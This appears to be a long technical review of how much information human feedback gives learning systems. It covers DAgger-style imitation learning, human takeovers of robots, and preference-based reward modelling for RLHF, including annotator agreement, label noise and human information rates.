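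Combining demonstrations with interactive labels can work better than using either alone. Li and Zhang constructed a task in which the trainer walks along a cliff edge and sometimes steps onto a safe slope. A wrong step on the edge is fatal, while one on the slope leads to a rest area, where a learner that doesn't know the way out stays for the rest of the run. The trainer never enters the rest area, so cloning gets no labels there. STAGGER's early policies fall off the cliff before they can learn much about the edge. A learner that starts with demonstrations of the edge and then gets a few labels in the rest area masters the task at a fraction of the labelling cost. On the walking robots, the combination also beat either method alone when interactive labels cost twice as much as demonstrated ones, provided the split between the two was well chosen.

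### A test with equal numbers of labels

*Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (Boyalakuntla, Pawar et al., 2026) gives the clearest evidence that labels are more useful when they cover states the learner itself reaches. In the study, a robot moves objects around on a crowded surface, choosing one of 16 pushing motions at each step, until its gripper can reach a target. Its arm often blocks the camera.

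DAgger usually produces more labels than cloning as well as different ones, so a plain comparison can't tell which of the two matters. Boyalakuntla and colleagues therefore trained policies on equal numbers of labels, with the same amount of training, and tested them on 511 new simulated scenes:

| Where the labels came from | Labels | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer's own runs | 26,373 | 66.7% |
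| States the learner reached | 26,373 | 87.8% |
| Trainer's own runs | 111,555 | 78.8% |
| Trainer's runs plus three rounds of DAgger | 111,555 | 90.7% |

Collecting the labels in the learner's states raised success by 21 percentage points, while collecting four times as many in the trainer's states raised it by 12.

The gains shrank quickly as the learner improved. The first round of DAgger added about 31,000 labels, for a gain of 20 percentage points. The second and third rounds each added about 27,000 labels, for a gain of at most 2 points, too little to distinguish reliably from zero. We would expect this if most labels in the later rounds matched what the learner would have done anyway.

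The number of labels is equal in the final training sets, but not necessarily across the whole teaching process. A policy had to drive the robot into the learner's states, and in the DAgger procedure that policy had already trained on the original 26,373 labels.

The trainer in this experiment was also a program. It had access to the exact position of every object, even behind the arm, and it labelled each state with a probability for each of the 16 motions. A person would usually name just one motion, which carries at most 4 bits and doesn't show how close the second choice was. The program also labelled strange states as reliably as ordinary ones. The experiment shows which states yield the most useful labels, but people may not be able to provide those labels.

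### People label badly when they are not in control

In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016), ten people taught a robot to push one object away from a cluster. Each person taught it once by steering it to demonstrate the task and once by labelling the robot's own runs, as in DAgger. After 60 trajectories, the robots trained on labels succeeded 40 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for those trained on demonstrations. This was a pilot study, but the difference was statistically significant.

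Laskey and colleagues suggest two causes. People who label afterwards never see what their suggested action would have done, so they have to imagine it. And a robot that has made several mistakes is often in a position that calls for a complicated manoeuvre, which the person would never have needed when doing the task themselves.

Random mistakes alone probably don't explain the gap. In a separate simulation, Laskey and colleagues had a program teach a robot to cross a grid using five possible moves, and replaced 30 per cent of the program's labels with random ones. If the random moves are spread evenly over all five, this cuts the most a label can convey from 2.32 bits to 1.05. Both ways of teaching needed more data, but both still reached the program's level at about the same rate. Independent errors average out with enough labels, but a systematic error, such as always steering too late,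 does not.

*MIND MELD*, by Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues, reports errors of this kind. Participants taught a simulated car to reach a ball without hitting obstacles. While the car drove itself, each participant turned a steering wheel to show how it should have steered. Some turned the wheel too early or too late, and some too far or not far enough.

Because these habits were fairly stable, a program could learn to correct them. Every participant first labelled a set of prepared drives for which a path planner had calculated the right steering angles. A network trained on data from 76 people learned how labelling habits relate to errors, and estimated the habits of 42 new participants. Its corrections improved the new participants' labels by 38 per cent. Cars that learned from the corrected labels reached the ball 2.1 times as often as cars trained with ordinary DAgger, and 2.6 times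 as often as those trained with cloning. Participants with longer delays tended to benefit more.

A label that is always half a second late conveys as much information as a punctual one, as long as the delay is known. Ordinary DAgger doesn't correct for the delay, so it attaches the label to the wrong state. Part of what looks like human error is therefore information lost by the training algorithm, and software can recover it. This requires a calibration session with known right answers, which exist for steering around obstacles but not for many household chores.

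The results of the two studies differ on whether uncorrected labels are worse than demonstrations. In Schrum and colleagues' study, cars trained with ordinary DAgger stopped somewhat closer to the ball than cars trained by behavioural cloning. Turning a wheel as the car moves may be easier than judging each state afterwards. The tasks and robots also differed.

### Taking over instead of labelling

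One remedy is to give the trainer real control. In *HG-DAgger* (human-gated DAgger), by Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, the learner drives a car while the trainer watches. When the trainer judges that the car is in danger, they take the wheel, drive to safety and hand control back. The program records labels only while the trainer is driving.

People steer by feeling how the vehicle responds, and Kelly and colleagues argue that DAgger disrupts this feedback. In the basic version, the trainer's actions have no effect on the vehicle. In the version that switches control at random from step to step, the vehicle seems to respond with a lag, and people overcorrect.

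Their car had to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road. All the methods started from 10,000 demonstrated labels and added at most 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily, while DAgger became erratic in the later rounds, when the learner had control more of the time. In a test on a real car with simulated obstacles, the cloned policy left the road six times and had one collision, the DAgger policy left the road once and had one collision, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. Kelly and colleagues warn that this test was too small to be conclusive.

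Takeovers avoid most of the labels that would only confirm the learner's behaviour. But they require a trainer who notices trouble in time, so they don't work for tasks where danger develops faster than a person can react.

### What the trainer's silence tells the learner

HG-DAgger discards everything that happens before a takeover, although a trainer who watches and does nothing also provides information. A run without a takeover yields one bit about the policy when half of all runs normally need help, but only 0.07 bits once that share falls to 5 per cent.

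The timing of a takeover can convey more. A takeover can happen at any step of a 600-step run, so its timing could carry up to 9.2 bits if every step were equally likely. If reaction time makes the timing accurate only to the nearest second, it can only identify one of the run's 30 seconds, which is at most 4.9 bits.

Spencer and colleagues built a method around this called Expert Intervention Learning. It treats the early part of a run as good enough, the last steps before the trainer takes over as bad, and the trainer's recovery as something to imitate. The learner fits a score for each action in each state so that the scores are consistent with all three judgements. A learner trained only on the recoveries may become excellent at recovering from trouble but do nothing to avoid it.

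They tried the method on a model car, a tenth of full size, that had to take a sharp right turn. A human trainer taught it with each method:

| Method | Trainer's labels until no collisions | Jerkiness of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | more than 1,680 (never achieved) | 0.0090 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 0.0217 |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 311 | 0.0135 |
| Human driver | – | 0.0114 |

Using the trainer's silence as feedback slightly increased the number of labels needed to avoid collisions here, but it made the car drive much more smoothly. With HG-DAgger, the car weaved along the track because it had trained mostly on emergency manoeuvres. In simulation, where the trainer was a program with perfectly consistent standards, the new method also needed the fewest labels.

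The method relies on the trainer to intervene as soon as the car leaves the acceptable region. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested how people decide when to intervene. Eight people supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks, for about 200,000 steps in total. The researchers judged each moment using a separately trained policy and its estimate of how promising each state and action was. The robot's current action was about equally good whether or not people took over. The difference was that the robot had made little or no progress in the steps before a takeover.

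A trainer who stays silent after a single bad action may therefore be waiting to see whether the robot recovers, rather than approving of the action. A takeover is better evidence about the whole preceding stretch of actions than about the last one. Trainers are also silent when they have looked away, so silence is informative only to the extent that the trainer is reliably paying attention.

Teegavarapu and colleagues used this finding to build a simulated trainer that tends to step in when progress stalls. They then ranked six learning algorithms by how well each learned from it, and the ranking exactly matched the one from real people. The ranking from a simulated trainer that reacted to single bad actions matched less closely. Results from this second kind of trainer may therefore be weak evidence of which method works best with people.

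### The cost of being interrupted

Watching for trouble takes up the trainer's time even when nothing goes wrong. If the robot asks for help instead, the trainer can do something else in the meantime, but each request interrupts it.

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, measure the burden on the trainer as

$$B = K\,(L+I),$$

where K is the number of takeovers in a run, I is the number of actions the trainer performs in each, and L is the time lost in switching attention to the robot and back, measured in steps. If L is large, one long takeover is cheaper than several short ones.

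ThriftyDAgger requests help when the robot's state is unfamiliar or risky. To detect unfamiliar states, the program trains several policies and checks whether they disagree. A state is risky if the robot is unlikely to finish the task from there. A familiar state can also be risky, such as when the robot is holding a ring just above a peg. The trainer sets a target for how often the robot may request help, and the program adjusts its thresholds to match.

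Hoque and colleagues tested ThriftyDAgger on a simulated arm that had to thread a ring over a peg. After training, the robot succeeded by itself in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger and 24 for cloning. SafeDAgger, an earlier method that requests help when it predicts that the robot's action will differ from the trainer's, also succeeded in 24. ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 49 when it used only one of its two criteria.

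ThriftyDAgger needed fewer takeovers but more of the trainer's actions. It averaged 0.88 takeovers and 43.6 trainer actions per successful run, against 3.89 takeovers and 19.8 actions for SafeDAgger. By the burden formula, ThriftyDAgger burdens the trainer less than SafeDAgger if each switch counts for more than about eight steps. HG-DAgger averaged 1.49 takeovers and 20.3 actions, which raises the threshold to 38 steps, but the formula doesn't count the time an HG-DAgger trainer spends watching.

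Ten people then supervised three of these robots at once. When the robots used methods that ask for help, people played a card-matching game between requests, but with HG-DAgger they had to watch the robots constantly.

| Method | Takeovers | Trainer's actions | Tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
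| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

LazyDAgger is a version of SafeDAgger that reduces switching by handing control back to the robot later. It needed nearly as many trainer actions as SafeDAgger but less than half as many takeovers, and the robots completed more tasks. This fits the idea that switching is much of the burden of supervision. The study measured how well people and robots worked together during supervision, so it doesn't show how much the robots learned from each takeover.

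Spencer and colleagues caution that people are sensitive to timing, and that a robot's sudden request for control can be harder to handle than a takeover they chose themselves. This matters more for a fast car than for a robot arm that can wait. The trainer should probably decide when to step in if there is a single fast vehicle. Requests make more sense with several slow robots, because nobody can watch them all.

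### How good are the corrections?

Teegavarapu and colleagues found that trainers' corrections were worse than ordinary demonstrations, even though a trainer who takes over has full control of the robot. People also often corrected the robot towards a different solution from the one it was learning, such as gripping an object from the left when the robot had nearly learned to grip it from the right. An algorithm that imitates every correction mixes the two solutions.

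Their method, Q-OIL, treats corrections as suggestions about what to try. The learner practises by reinforcement learning, with a reward for completing the task and a small bonus for the actions people took during takeovers. Only those actions earn the bonus, because otherwise the learner could come to value the mistakes that lead people to intervene. As takeovers become rarer, the task reward increasingly outweighs the bonus.

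On three tasks with a real robot arm, Q-OIL achieved 10 to 50 per cent higher success rates than other methods, with almost 30 per cent less human effort. Q-OIL also improved a large pretrained robot model. The robot then put a bottle in the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 attempts, while the best competing method never did. Only one person supervised the arm in the three-task tests. The task reward is also a separate source of information, so we can't credit the whole gain to better use of the corrections.

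The trainer's workload usually falls as the learner improves. In *I3L* (2026), three operators with different levels of experience taught a robot arm to hang up a mug, with 25 runs in each of three rounds. The share of time they spent in control, averaged over all runs so far, fell from 16.1 to 11.8 per cent for one operator, from 34.6 to 19.9 for another, and from 16.4 to 14.7 for the third. If all runs were equally long, the operator who started at 34.6 per cent averaged about 13 per cent over the last two rounds, close to the other two. Some of the decline could come from operators growing more tolerant of the robot's mistakes.

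Each takeover also implies a comparison, because the trainer preferred their own action to the learner's. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) turns each comparison into a series of preference labels. The program predicts which states the learner would have reached next, and in each of them labels the trainer's action as better than the learner's. The extra labels contain no new information from the trainer, since they all follow from a single decision. They help if the same correction would still have been right a few steps later, which the method assumes. The researchers have so far tested the method only in simulation.

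## How much does a choice between two behaviours reveal?

A trainer who takes over from a robot has to be able to do the task. In preference learning, the trainer only watches two attempts and picks the better one, so people can teach a backflip that they couldn't perform or steer a robot through. The drawback is that each answer is very short.

### From choices to scores

Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the approach to two research groups that introduced it independently in 2011. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), scaled it up to modern neural networks. Their method runs three processes side by side:

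1. The policy performs the task and improves by reinforcement learning, with the reward model's scores as its reward.
2. A program takes two short clips from these runs and shows them to the trainer, who picks the better one. The trainer can also mark them as equally good or as impossible to compare.
3. The program refits the reward model to all the choices so far.

With a language model, the trainer reads two responses to the same request instead of watching two clips.

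The Bradley-Terry model links the scores to the choices:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

The left side is the probability that the trainer prefers A to B, and $r_A$ and $r_B$ are their scores. A clip's score is the sum of the scores of its steps. The probability is 50 per cent when the scores are equal, 73 per cent when A leads by one point, and 95 per cent when A leads by three.

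Training minimises the same log loss as in behavioural cloning. If the reward model scores A one point above B and the trainer picks A, the surprise is 0.45 bits. If the trainer picks B, it is 1.89 bits. Training raises the chosen attempt's score relative to the other's, and does so more strongly after a surprising choice. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the most common way to train a reward model.

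This formula depends only on the difference between the scores. Adding 100 points to both leaves every prediction unchanged, so Christiano and colleagues shift the scores to an average of zero. When trainers choose inconsistently between two attempts, the fitted scores are close. If they pick A in 73 of 100 cases, the best fit puts A one point ahead. A reward model can therefore learn degrees of preference from many binary choices, although *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out that a large difference looks small if few trainers notice it.

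According to the formula, mistakes become extremely rare as the gap between two attempts grows, but real trainers sometimes press the wrong key even when the better clip is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that 10 per cent of answers are random, which changes the predicted probability from P to 0.9P + 0.05. Otherwise, one mistake on a pair ten points apart would add 14 bits to the loss and could distort the scores badly. The adjustment limits the loss from any single answer to 4.3 bits.

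### The ceiling of one bit

A choice between two attempts has two possible answers, so it yields at most one bit of information. It yields the full bit only if the learner assigns both answers equal probability and the trainer never errs. Adding a third option, "equally good", raises the maximum to 1.58 bits, but reaching it requires trainers to choose all three options equally often.

A choice provides less information when the learner can already partly predict it. If the learner assigns one answer a probability of 90 per cent, the choice provides at most 0.47 bits, and at 99 per cent it provides at most 0.08 bits.

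A choice reveals less when earlier choices make it predictable. Suppose a trainer with perfectly consistent preferences compares every pair among ten plans for loading a dishwasher, which takes 45 choices. The plans have 3,628,800 possible orders, so the full ranking contains 21.8 bits, an average of only 0.48 bits per choice. If the trainer prefers A to B and B to C, they will also prefer A to C, so the learner gains nothing by asking about that pair. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that a program can skip such pairs by choosing each question based on earlier answers, but that in practice people usually label pairs in batches.

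A choice with a low yield can still have a large effect. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that a single bit can decide between a perfect candidate and a poor one. Yield measures how much the learner's uncertainty falls, which may be only weakly related to how much its performance improves.

### What noise takes away

If the two answers are equally likely and the trainer errs at a rate e, the yield is

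$$1-H(e),\qquad H(e)=-e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e).$$

If a trainer answers at random 10 per cent of the time, half of those answers are right by luck, so 5 per cent of all answers are wrong. Each answer then provides 0.71 bits of information instead of 1. Answering at random 10 per cent of the time therefore loses 29 per cent of the information, because the learner can't tell which answers were random.

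Trainer errors and predictable answers both reduce the information a choice provides. If the learner is already 90 per cent sure which attempt is better, the choice yields 0.47 bits when the trainer never errs and 0.30 bits when the trainer errs 5 per cent of the time.

It is hard to reduce both losses at once. When one attempt is obviously better, the trainer rarely errs, but the learner can often predict the answer. When the attempts are close, both the learner and the trainer are unsure which is better. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if the learner knows that two attempts are one point apart but thinks either is equally likely to be better, the choice yields 0.16 bits. With a gap of three points it would yield 0.72 bits, but the learner is less likely to be unsure which attempt is better when the gap is that large.

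In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected experts' choices between long research reports written by AI. They kept only the two best reports on each question to get close pairs, because pairs with an obvious winner teach less about fine differences. However, *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that people agree less with one another when the systems they compare are similar in quality.

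### Nine hundred choices for a backflip

Christiano and colleagues tested their method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, without letting the learner see the true score. Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds on average to compare two. For comparison, they trained learners on labels from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true score.

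With 700 human choices per robotics task, the learners did nearly as well as ones trained directly on the true score. On those tasks, human choices were between half as efficient and just as efficient as synthetic ones. With 5,500 human choices per Atari game, the learners improved substantially on most games but often did worse than learners trained on the true score. They often did about as well as learners given 40 per cent fewer synthetic choices.

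Ordinary mistakes would be enough to explain these gaps. A balanced choice conveys 1 bit when it is free of errors, 0.60 bits at an error rate of 8 per cent, and 0.50 bits at 11 per cent. The comparison is rough, though, because each human result comes from a single training run.

In two tasks, people taught better than the program did. The contractors who taught Ant, a four-legged robot, had instructions to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and this guidance turned out to be useful. In the racing game Enduro, the score rises only when the player passes other cars, but people rewarded any progress towards passing them, so their choices contained information that was missing from the true score. In Qbert, by contrast, the learner never got past the first level with human feedback, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

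The length of the clips also matters. The learner would have needed many more comparisons to do as well with single frames. It learned more from each clip when the clips were longer, but less from each frame. Cutting clips below one or two seconds saved the trainer little time, so shorter clips would probably have lowered the information rate.

More detailed answers did not always help either. When the program gave the exact total score of each clip instead of choosing the better of two, the robots learned much worse. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the scores varied too widely in scale for the network to predict them easily. In the Atari games, neither kind of answer was consistently better.

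The timing of the comparisons also mattered. When the program collected them all at the start of training, one learner in the game Pong avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the rallies became very long. DAgger solves a similar problem by labelling the states that the current policy reaches.

The best-known result is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. No score existed for this behaviour, so one of the researchers taught it to the robot with 900 choices in less than an hour. Another simulated robot learned to run on one leg from 800 choices. A car in the video game Enduro learned from about 1,300 choices to stay level with the traffic.

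OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes teaching a simulated robot to backflip as needing "900 bits of feedback", which is the most that 900 two-way choices can convey. If 5 per cent of the choices are wrong, they convey at most about 640 bits, or 80 bytes, as much as one line of plain text. The choices only had to define the goal, since the robot learned how to move from about 70 hours of simulated practice. Writing a reward function for the same trick by hand took two hours and produced a less elegant backflip.

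### From clips to conversations

Judging a pair of chatbot responses takes much longer than judging a pair of two-second clips. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons of chatbot responses. The average pair comes with about 2,600 characters of earlier conversation, and each response adds about 1,700. Together they come to roughly 1,000 words, or four minutes of reading. At one bit per choice, a person gives at most 0.004 bits a second, compared with 0.25 for someone who judges a pair of clips in four seconds.

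The trainers have changed as well. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries worked on HelpSteer3-Preference. Those who judged science questions needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed experience as software engineers. Three to five people rated how much better one response in each pair was and explained why in a sentence or two. Answers like these can carry more information than a binary choice, but Lambert notes in the textbook chapter *Preference Data* that several projects collect graded answers and then reduce them to a binary choice for training.

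According to Lambert, a small contract for human preference data costs about $500,000. This is one reason many teams now use AI judgements or a ready-made reward model instead. For example, *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, includes a stage of "reinforcement learning from human feedback" that takes only the prompts from an older preference dataset and uses a public reward model to score the new responses. No person judges these responses, so the stage adds no new information about what people want.

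AI judges are also noisy. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) had three AI models compare pairs of chatbot responses in both orders. Swapping the order reversed the verdict for 24 to 45 per cent of pairs, depending on the model. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people chose between chatbot responses written with and without access to their personal history. An AI judge that saw the same history matched their clear preferences only 59.6 per cent of the time. If both answers are equally common, each verdict provides 0.03 bits of information about what the user wants.

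### What agreement between trainers implies

Nobody can look up a trainer's error rate, because there is no answer key for which response is better. Researchers measure how often two trainers agree instead. If both choose independently and each errs at a rate e, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$a=(1-e)^2+e^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad e=\frac{1-\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that people comparing summaries agree with each other 73 per cent of the time, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports 72.6 per cent for chatbot responses. An agreement rate of 73 per cent implies that each trainer errs 16 per cent of the time. At that error rate, a balanced choice provides only 0.36 bits, so almost two thirds of the information is lost.

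Newer datasets have similar rates. Lv and colleagues collected 5,651 comparisons, each judged by at least three experts with a master's degree or higher, and any two experts agreed 71.4 per cent of the time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* measured how often people agree with themselves. Ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and chose the same response 68 per cent of the time.

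| Who compared what | Agreement | Implied errors | Yield in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, hardest pairs of summaries | 65% | 23% | 0.23 |
| Trainers, summaries | 73% | 16% | 0.36 |
| Trainers, chatbot responses | 72.6% | 16% | 0.36 |
| A second group in the same project | 77.3% | 13% | 0.44 |
| Experts, research reports | 71.4% | 17% | 0.34 |
| The same person three days later | 68% | 20% | 0.28 |

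The last row is based on only 75 comparisons. It may also overstate the errors, because a person who switched from a preference to a tie counted as inconsistent.

Ties make other agreement rates hard to compare with these. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), experts comparing research ideas agreed on 56.8 per cent of pairs, with ties counted as half a vote for each side. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of answers, and in 63 per cent of their disagreements one person called a tie while another picked a side. When two people both picked a side, they agreed well.

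Asking several people about the same pair makes its label more reliable, but it uses the trainers' time less efficiently than asking them about different pairs. If each answer has a 16 per cent chance of being wrong, three answers about the same pair yield 0.71 bits in total. Taking the majority verdict lowers the error rate to 7 per cent and retains 0.64 bits. Three answers about unrelated pairs would yield 1.09 bits.

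### Is there a shared truth to be wrong about?

The calculation assumes that one response in every pair really is better, that trainers err independently, and that they err equally often on every pair. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) states the first assumption ("A latent true preference exists") and uses disagreements to estimate how reliable each trainer is.

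A single trainer agreed with the researchers 72 per cent of the time, while the majority of three trainers agreed with them 77 per cent of the time. If trainers made independent errors at the same rate on every pair, taking a majority would raise the figure to 78 per cent. If they instead all agreed on the easy pairs and tossed a coin on the rest, taking a majority wouldn't raise it at all. By this rough check, the simple model fits the summary data quite well.

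It fits chatbot responses less well. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. The judges clearly disagreed about which response was better in 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2. The researchers classified over 75 per cent of the disagreements as involving matters of taste, such as length and format, or requests open to interpretation. Errors in the responses contributed to 14 per cent of the disagreements in one dataset and 24 per cent in the other.

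When people disagree because their tastes differ, how much a choice reveals depends on whose preference the learner needs to know. A perfectly consistent trainer can convey a full bit about their own taste with each choice. But if two people agree on 73 per cent of balanced choices, one person's answer gives only 0.16 bits about what the other would choose, whether they disagree because of errors or taste. The same limit would apply to a dishwasher robot that learned its owner's preferences from strangers' choices.

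Taste can't be the whole explanation, because people also contradict themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some answers reflect no preference, such as when someone has to rate a reply to a routine greeting. When they removed the least consistent annotators from a dataset about harmful content, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

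Jha compared two kinds of trainer directly. In MultiPref, two paid crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair. The two experts gave different answers half the time, on a scale that allowed ties. When the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers did too, the two groups still chose opposite winners in 9.2 per cent of cases. Much of this disagreement could come from individual error rather than a difference between experts and crowdworkers. If all four people shared the same standards and erred independently 16 per cent of the time, the two groups would still choose opposite winners in about 7 per cent of such cases.

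Despite these disagreements, both groups' choices put the six AI models in MultiPref in the same order. Identifying one order of six models takes only 9.5 bits, and the dataset contains 10,461 comparisons, so noise can easily average out. Jha warns that averaging doesn't protect a reward model in the same way, because it learns from the individual labels.

### What a choice leaves out

A choice reveals which attempt the trainer prefers, but not how strongly. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) explains why strength matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one way of loading the dishwasher gives an excellent result nine times out of ten and breaks the dishes the tenth time, while another always gives a mediocre result. Every owner ranks excellent above mediocre and mediocre above broken. If those outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 points, the risky method is better, averaging 9 points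 against 5. If broken dishes are worth −100 instead, the risky method averages −1 and the mediocre one is better. Two owners could therefore rank the three outcomes identically but need the robot to use different methods.

Kaufmann and colleagues infer something about the strength of a preference from how long a person takes to answer, since quick answers often indicate strong preferences. In tests with simulated trainers, their method needed 61 to 83 per cent as much data as the standard Bradley-Terry fit to reach the same performance. Real response times are a noisier signal because they also depend on the person and on how much there is to read.

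A choice also doesn't show which difference between the attempts mattered. Zhang and colleagues give an example of two responses, one of 356 words and one of 53, to a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. Someone who picks the long one may like the detail, the list of factors to consider, or a particular piece of advice. If the responses differ in five respects and only one decided the choice, identifying it takes another 2.3 bits, more than two more choices could provide even without noise.

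The learner has to guess what fills this gap, and its guess may be superficial. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models trained on conflicting preferences tended to rely on irrelevant features such as text format. Written explanations can help. *RRC* (2026) trained some reward models to reproduce the trainers' reasons, while its standard reward models used only the binary labels.

A choice also doesn't reveal whether either attempt is good. Lambert points out that the chosen response is only better than the alternative, and that both may be wrong. A trainer who picks the less damaging of two ways to load crystal glasses may still consider both unacceptable.

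### Measuring noise and information in preference datasets

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) tried to measure the quality of four public preference datasets by comparing their size, noise and information content. They trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on each dataset.

The size of a preference dataset was a poor guide to how well reward models trained on it performed. On a general test, reward models trained on 10,000 examples from a dataset called SafeRLHF did better than those trained on 140,000 from HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset. More data only slightly improved accuracy on pairs from the same dataset, and sometimes reduced accuracy on the general test.

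To test the effect of noise, Shen and colleagues deliberately flipped labels. With 30 per cent of them reversed, the reward models still reached 79 to 95 per cent of their best accuracy. Yet by the noise calculation, this much flipping removes most of the information in each choice, cutting it from 0.36 to 0.05 bits if 16 per cent of the labels were wrong to begin with.

Accuracy can stay high despite wrong labels because it depends only on which response gets the higher score. As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, the better response still wins more often than it loses, and a large dataset can make that visible. The wrong labels did make the reward models less confident, moving their predicted probabilities towards 50 per cent. Reporting accuracy as a percentage of a model's best accuracy also makes the results look better than they are, because guessing already gets half the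 pairs right. If a model's best accuracy were 70 per cent, 79 per cent of that would be about 55 per cent, which is barely better than guessing.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of wrong labels in five datasets, using software that flags suspicious ones. The estimates range from 1.4 per cent for PKU-SafeRLHF to 39 per cent for HH-RLHF and 48 per cent for SHP, which is based on Reddit posts. If the 39 per cent estimate is accurate, each choice in HH-RLHF provides only 0.035 bits of information.

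The true error rate is probably lower. Pan and colleagues treat each response as having its own label, but HH-RLHF and SHP record only which of two responses people preferred, so a good response that lost to a better one may look like a labelling error. HelpSteer and UltraFeedback contain ratings of individual responses, and the estimated error rates for them are only 3.6 and 6.1 per cent.

Published agreement rates can also overstate how much people agree. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Before calculating it, they kept only the three most similar judgements of each pair and discarded pairs on which even those three differed widely. Such selection raises agreement whatever the quality of the judgements. If five people answered a yes/no question by tossing coins, at least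 three of them would always agree. For the earlier *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for helpfulness was 0.47 at first and 0.71 after similar selection and further quality checks. The filtered labels may well be better for training, but the unfiltered kappa is a better guide to how much one more judgement would reveal.

Shen and colleagues measured the information content of a preference pair by how much its two responses differ in meaning, assuming that near-identical responses provide little information. Training on the more dissimilar pairs often helped the smallest reward model but made little difference to the larger ones. Dissimilarity is at best a rough measure of how much a choice reveals, because one of two very different responses can be obviously better, in which case the choice reveals little. It also ignores what the model has already learned. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this with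 an extreme case. If a language model has already been trained on a preference dataset, the same dataset should be less useful for turning it into a reward model.

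## What limits the person giving the feedback?

A trainer takes about four seconds to compare two short clips and gives the learner at most one bit, or about 0.25 bits a second. People handle information much faster than that in other tasks, so slow thinking can't be the main reason comparisons yield so little.

### How fast people act on information

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, reviewed measurements spanning most of a century and concluded that deliberate human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second. In one of their examples, a skilled typist copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist works at about 10 bits a second. The count includes only differences that matter for the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that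 pressing a key slightly harder adds no information because it doesn't change the text.

The same method works for feats of memory. A Rubik's cube has 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible positions, so memorising one means taking in 65 bits. A champion at solving the cube blindfolded memorises the position in about 5.5 seconds.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Comparing two short clips (upper limit) | 0.25 |
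| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key for whichever lamp lights up | 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Memorising a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |

At one bit per character, a talk at 160 words a minute conveys 13 bits a second. *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019) reports a higher rate for speech, about 39 bits a second. The researchers recorded 170 people reading the same short texts in 17 languages, then multiplied syllables per second by the average information in a syllable. They left out pauses, and they predicted each syllable only from the one before it in the same word. A listener who follows the sentence can predict much more, so Zheng and Meister consider the figure too high.

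These rates are only partly comparable with a trainer's, because they measure how closely a person's actions follow the situation, whereas yield measures how much an answer reveals about the trainer's wishes. A typist who copies a manuscript at 10 bits a second reveals nothing about their own preferences. The figure is better read as a rough limit on how fast a trainer could express a wish they had already worked out. At that rate, a trainer could express about 40 bits in four seconds, but a comparison conveys at most one.

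The limit may not hold for physical skills. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but noted that unconscious processes such as walking could run much faster (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, 2025). A demonstration records the trainer's balance and grip as well as their decisions, so it could convey more than 10 bits a second to a robot that still has to learn how to move.

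### Most of the time goes on watching and reading

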